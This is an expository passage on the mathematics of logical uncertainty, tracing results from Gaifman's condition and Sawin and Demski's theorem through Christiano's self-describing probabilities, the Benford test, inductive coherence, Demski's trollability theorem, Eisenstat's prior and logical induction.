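Hutter and colleagues instead kept Gaifman's condition. They wanted a prior that fits any consistent probabilities already given for some sentences, reduces to ordinary deduction when those probabilities are 0 and 1, learns by Bayes' rule and can confirm universal hypotheses. They proved that such priors exist, but their construction, described earlier, needs a list of the sentences that have a model with named witnesses. A sentence of pure arithmetic has such a model exactly when it is true, so no program can make the list. *Logical Induction*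 (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats computability as a basic requirement for reasoning under logical uncertainty and sets the proposal aside because it has no computable approximation.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Since full compliance is impossible, one might require a converging procedure to satisfy the condition only for Π1 sentences. PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so the procedure's probability for each true Π1 sentence would have to tend to 1. Will Sawin and Demski studied this requirement at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced their result that any computable procedure that meets this requirement and has some plausible coherence properties gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

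A self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Let P_t(φ) be the procedure's guess for φ at time t. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to

"for every T there is a later t with P_t(G) < 0.01".

G is a Π2 sentence, because a computer can run the procedure and check each guess. Suppose G is false. Then, for some T, the sentence "After T, the guess for G is always at least 0.01" is true. This sentence is Π1, so the guess for it tends to 1. PA proves that it contradicts G, so the guess for G must tend to 0, which is impossible if that guess stays at or above 0.01. So G is true, which means that the guess for G falls below 0.01 infinitely often, and its limit, if it has one, is at most 0.01.

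Any other positive threshold would also work. Replacing 0.01 with 10^−1,000,000 makes G only a few symbols longer, so a short sentence can have an extremely small probability.

Gaifman and Snir's theorem about the ravens that code arithmetical truth also involves a Π2 sentence, but it doesn't cover this case, because their priors assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and G is a sentence of pure arithmetic.

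### Which assumption to drop

The argument uses three assumptions about the procedure:

- A program can compute each guess.
- The guesses for every true Π1 sentence tend to 1.
- In the limit, the guesses respect what PA proves about how sentences exclude or imply one another.

It needs convergence only to ensure that G has a limiting probability. If we also assume that the guesses converge for every sentence to a coherent assignment, the assumptions contradict each other. To show this, we can turn the guesses for a sentence into a verdict that becomes "yes" when the guess reaches 2/3, becomes "no" when it falls to 1/3, and otherwise stays the same. If the guesses converge, the verdict changes only finitely often. We then take a sentence H that is equivalent to "the verdict on H is eventually 'no' for good".

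If the verdict settles on "no" after some time T, then "the verdict on H is 'no' at every time after T" is a true Π1 sentence that implies H. The probability of H then tends to 1, and the verdict switches to "yes". If the verdict settles on "yes", a similar Π1 sentence refutes H, the probability of H tends to 0, and the verdict switches to "no". The verdict therefore cannot settle on either answer, so no computable procedure converges to a coherent assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition, even for just Π1 sentences. Sawin and Demski's conclusion therefore matters for procedures whose guesses need not always settle, or whose coherence is weaker.

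Dropping computability makes Hutter and colleagues' priors an option again. Dropping the third assumption is hard to defend, because the procedure would then become certain of a sentence that PA proves incompatible with G while still giving G non-negligible probability.

A procedure can give up convergence. One such procedure goes through proofs from shortest to longest and lets them use any Π1 sentence with no known counterexample as an extra axiom. It discards a proof once a counterexample is found to a Π1 sentence the proof relies on. It gives φ probability 1 if the first remaining proof that settles φ proves it, and 0 if that proof refutes it. The procedure therefore eventually assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and everything that PA derives from such sentences, but its probability for G switches between 0 and 1 forever.

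The remaining option is to tolerate permanent doubt about some true Π1 sentences, as Demski's prior does and as logical induction later did. But the doubt cannot be negligible, say one in a million, for all of them. The argument about H still works if the procedure gives each true Π1 sentence a limit of at least 0.9 instead of 1, and with verdict thresholds closer to 1/2, it works for 0.51 as well. Every coherent limit-computable assignment therefore gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below 0.51, even though PA proves each of its instances. The sentences that the argument produces are about the procedure's own future guesses, so someone who cares only about ordinary number theory might accept doubt about them. But the argument does not rule out large doubt about more familiar sentences.

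## How did Christiano and MIRI get from these ideas to logical induction?

MIRI wanted a theory of logical uncertainty because an AI system would have to judge programs it had not run, including programs it had written as its own successors. A program's output follows from its code and input, so a logically omniscient reasoner is never unsure of it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of choosing between two sorting programs for a particular data set. Running both would show which is faster, but the purpose is to choose without doing so. In a document on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, MIRI explains that its researchers worked with formal logic because claims about programs can be written as logical sentences. Putting probabilities on sentences seemed to them the simplest setting in which to study a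 reasoner with limited powers of deduction.

### A coherent assignment that describes itself

Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, first applied coherent assignments to a different problem, self-reference. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language with its own truth predicate can express the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". The post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* mentions two older responses: a tower of languages, each describing truth in the language below it, and a third truth value, "undefined". Christiano and his co-authors instead replaced truth values with probabilities.

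Christiano and MIRI added a symbol P for probability to the language and asked for a coherent assignment of probabilities that is right about its own values to any finite precision. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the assignment must give probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

Let W be a sentence equivalent to "P(W) is below 0.3". If W had probability 0.2, the assignment would give probability 1 to "P(W) is below 0.3", and therefore to W, which is a contradiction. If W had probability 0.4, the assignment would have to give W probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. The assignment then gives probability 1 to the claim that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only probability 0.3 to the claim that P(W) is below 0.3.

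To show that such an assignment exists, they matched each coherent assignment with all the coherent assignments that describe it correctly in this sense. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields an assignment that describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute this assignment, which gives every theorem probability 1 because it is coherent. It therefore doesn't help someone who wonders whether a large number is prime.

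### Relaxing coherence

Christiano turned to bounded reasoners in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), which MIRI described as a broader look at probability and knowledge before further work on truth. He proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. The main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough that a bounded reasoner can satisfy it, while preserving useful inferences and the ability to learn correctly from evidence.

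In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues group Gaifman's model with Hacking's 1967 proposal. Both let a reasoner violate the rule "if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)" until it has proved the implication. In Gaifman's model, only proofs inside the agent's set of sentences constrain its probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues object that both proposals leave open which probabilities to assign before the reasoner finds the proof. In Gaifman's primality example, for instance, the laws of local probability did not determine the prior.

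Christiano also suggested treating a mathematical theory as latent structure, a hidden pattern that constrains what we observe. Suppose all the calculators in a shop agree on every multiplication anyone has tried. The hypothesis that they follow the laws of arithmetic explains this agreement and predicts their answers to multiplications nobody has tried. Observations of physical objects can then be evidence about numbers, which fits Gaifman's comparison between moving stones and doing division.

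Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein surveyed the field in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (2015), part of MIRI's research agenda, and judged that no satisfactory theory existed yet. They describe a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone who has the machine's blueprint but has not worked out which chute the ball will come out of must consider both, although one outcome contradicts the blueprint. Soares and Fallenstein ask what these impossible possibilities are and what prior probabilities a reasoner should give them.

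### Frequencies and logical relations

Convergence to a coherent assignment does not answer this, because a procedure could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof, then raise it to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. In 2015 and 2016, MIRI researchers formulated two stronger requirements and found an algorithm for each.

One requirement, the Benford test, concerns frequencies. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Nobody is likely to learn its first digit. But the tower is a power of 3, and the fraction of powers of 3 that begin with 1 is log10(2), or about 0.301, so this seems the only reasonable probability that the tower begins with 1. The test uses an endless series of such numbers, each vastly larger than the last, and requires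 the probabilities assigned to "the first digit is 1" to approach log10(2).

A program could pass by having 0.301 built in, so a generalised test covers every series of claims that looks random, with some frequency p, to programs that run within a time limit. Such a program may pick out any part of the series. Among the first m claims it picks, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

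c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where K is the length of the program and c is a constant for the whole series. Independent coin tosses would stay within a band of this shape. At m = 10,000, the part after K is about 0.015. If every second claim in the series were true 60% of the time, a short program could pick those claims out and the series would not count as random.

The algorithm that passes this test searches for a simple reference class that contains the claim and has no subclass with a clearly different frequency of true claims. It then answers with the frequency among members whose truth it already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues say its main drawback is that they did not try to satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit.

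The other requirement concerns logical relations. Take a program f that, given n, returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" exclude each other, and a good reasoner should notice this without running f. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues write M_n(φ) for a procedure's probability for φ at stage n. They call the procedure inductively coherent if:

- its probability for a contradiction tends to 0;
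- M_n(φ_n) converges whenever PA proves that each φ_n implies φ_(n+1);
- M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

The conditions apply to series of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time. The proofs that relate the sentences may be enormously longer. Since stage n deals with the nth sentence, the procedure has to recognize the pattern at about the time each sentence appears, without waiting for the proof.

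If every φ_n is a theorem, we can let the other two sentences be contradictions. Exactly one of the three is then true, so M_n(φ_n) must tend to 1. Series that repeat one sentence forever are also easy to list, so the conditions apply to them and imply that the procedure converges to a coherent assignment. The variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs is inductively coherent.

Inductive coherence doesn't require sensible probabilities for individual digits, such as one near 10% for "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". The Benford algorithm would give that claim a probability near 10%, but it estimates a frequency for each class of claims and ignores logical links between classes. MIRI reported that the methods for achieving inductive coherence didn't seem to help with matching frequencies, or vice versa. Inductive coherence came out of logic, whereas the work on frequencies had moved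 towards online learning, in which a predictor improves as it sees the outcomes of earlier forecasts. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* lists as an open question whether one procedure could meet both requirements.

### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Another approach was to keep Bayes' rule and condition on theorems as they are proved, much as Gaifman had proposed in 2004. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that this can fail badly. The simplest form of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

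Suppose a program can calculate P for every sentence of arithmetic, P obeys propositional logic, and no theorem of PA has probability 0. Let x be a sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Then some theorem t satisfies P(t|x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then compare P(s|x) with 1/2 for each sentence s and so sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. No program can do this, by a standard result of computability theory.

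Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Conditionalising on this weaker theorem removes the cases in which x is true and t is false, which carry at least half of x's probability. It keeps every case in which x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

If x has probability 0.8, its odds are 4:1. After the update they are at most 2:1. The same argument applies to the updated probabilities, so another theorem brings the odds down to at most 1:1, and after ten theorems they are at most 1:256. An adversary can instead raise the probability of x by using "not x" in place of x. As long as the probability hasn't reached 0 or 1, the adversary can keep moving it up and down without saying anything false. This can also happen to sentences that PA will later settle, so a reasoner may be almost certain of a false sentence just before seeing it refuted.

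Suppose t has probability 1/2 whether or not x is true. Learning "x implies t" then lowers the odds of x from 4:1 to 2:1. Learning t as well would bring them back to 4:1, because t rules out half of the cases where x is true and half of the cases where x is false. The trick therefore depends on the adversary withholding t and moving on to another theorem.

Demski worried more about reasoners misleading themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order than about hostile strangers. A discussion at MIRI produced the suggestion that the reasoner should allow for how the proofs were selected. Similarly, if a person shows you balls from a pit, what you conclude about the colours depends on how you think the person is choosing them. Demski's follow-up *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016) sketches an argument that misleading theorems are fairly easy to find, which rules out some ways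 around the problem. Demski had hoped to avoid such trouble by updating on "PA proves t" instead of on t, but the theorem covers that version too. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski concluded that this choice of model for bounded rationality was highly questionable.

The theorem doesn't apply to Gaifman's 2004 rule as long as the agent stays within a fixed finite set of sentences. The sorting argument needs probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic, whereas a program can sort a finite set from a stored list. With k basic sentences, there are at most 2^k cases. Each update that changes anything eliminates at least one case, so the swings must end.

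Gaifman's agent also takes in whole proofs. The obvious proof of "x implies t" has t as one of its lines, so the agent becomes certain of t at the same time, and the odds in the 4:1 example would not change. An adversary could get around this with a proof that carries the assumption x through every line, so that t never appears alone. The full danger returns if the sets grow forever and a single computable prior supplies all the probabilities. Gaifman's rule allows such a prior but doesn't require it.

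### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian reasoner that resists this treatment, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Like Demski's 2012 prior, it draws random sentences, but it checks only for contradictions in propositional logic, which a program can detect. The new idea is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which theorems arrive. If s is the fifth theorem to arrive, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence drawn is s", not just on s.

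Suppose each draw has a chance of 1/1000 of producing x and 1/2000 of producing "not x". Until the theorems settle x, either sentence could come next, so the probability of x can't fall below 0.001 or rise above 0.9995. Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge to a limit that depends on which sentences arrive but not on their order. If every theorem of PA eventually arrives, the limit is coherent over PA.

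A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) pointed out that the bounds give little protection. The chances of all sentences sum to 1, so at most a thousand sentences can have a chance of 1/1000 or more. For any margin, however small, the bounds keep only finitely many sentences that far from 0 and 1. They don't stop the others from swinging between, say, 0.001 and 0.999. Convergence implies that the swings eventually stop, but an adversary may cause a great many of them first.

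### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

More than a year before Demski presented Eisenstat's result, Garrabrant and colleagues had met both earlier requirements by giving up conditionalisation on theorems. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices. On day n, a share in φ costs P_n(φ) dollars, and it is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Traders see the prices and place orders while a slow deductive process releases theorems. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows at most polynomially with n.

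Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that obeys propositional logic and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

If "f(n) = 0" costs $0.70 and "f(n) = 1" costs $0.50, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1. If the claims in the Benford test stayed at $0.50, a trader could sell them and gain about $0.20 a share on average. If either mispricing lasted forever, the market would be exploitable, so a logical inductor learns both logical relations and frequencies.

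The same reasoning shows that a logical inductor's prices converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. If the price of a sentence kept moving between $0.30 and $0.70, a trader could gain $0.40 each time by buying low and selling high.

The existence of such prices is less obvious, because they have to be set in anticipation of trades that depend on them. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. If traders buy it below $0.50 and sell it at $0.50 or above, they trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each order to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another then does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and sets each day's prices so that this trader has nothing to gain. As in the 2013 paper on truth, continuity allows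 a fixed point where a sharp rule would produce a paradox.

Like Gaifman's agent, the algorithm assigns explicit probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time. But Gaifman's agent has to respect every local proof at every stage. The new criterion constrains only long-run behaviour, so a logical inductor would still be one if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense.

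### Where logical induction breaks the 1964 condition

The limit of a logical inductor over PA is a coherent probability assignment, so we can test it against Gaifman's condition. The consistency of PA is again the simplest case. It is a universal statement, and each of its instances is a theorem, so the probability of every instance tends to 1, as does the probability of every finite conjunction of instances. Gaifman's condition therefore requires the probability of the universal statement to tend to 1 as well.

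A trader could buy a share in "PA is inconsistent" when the price falls to 1/2, another when it falls to 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect shares without limit. PA never refutes this sentence, so on every day some admissible assignment of truth values makes all the shares pay out, and the trader would exploit the market. The price of "PA is inconsistent" therefore stays above some positive number, and the price of "PA is consistent" ends up below 1.

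The argument works for any sentence that PA doesn't prove, so a logical inductor is non-dogmatic about all of them. This differs from Gaifman's approach because the trader gets credit for winnings in models with non-standard proofs of a contradiction, and Gaifman's condition gives those models no weight.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the failure. They list seventeen desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty. The thirteenth, "Gaifman Inductivity", requires belief in a Π1 sentence to approach certainty as the reasoner sees all of its instances. They attribute it to Gaifman's 1964 paper, but their version is narrower than his condition, which covers formulas of any complexity. Their version also constrains how a reasoner learns, whereas his condition is an equation on a single assignment of probabilities.

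They point out that the demand is incompatible with computability and coherence in the limit, and cite Sawin and Demski's theorem, but they don't argue that the demand is unreasonable. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two items on the list, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten more follow from these two, including limit coherence and non-dogmatism. Because the algorithm is computable and coherent in the limit, it cannot satisfy the thirteenth item, which is the demand itself.

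The shortfall can be large. The limit of a logical inductor is coherent and limit-computable, so by the earlier bound it assigns some true Π1 sentence a probability below 0.51.
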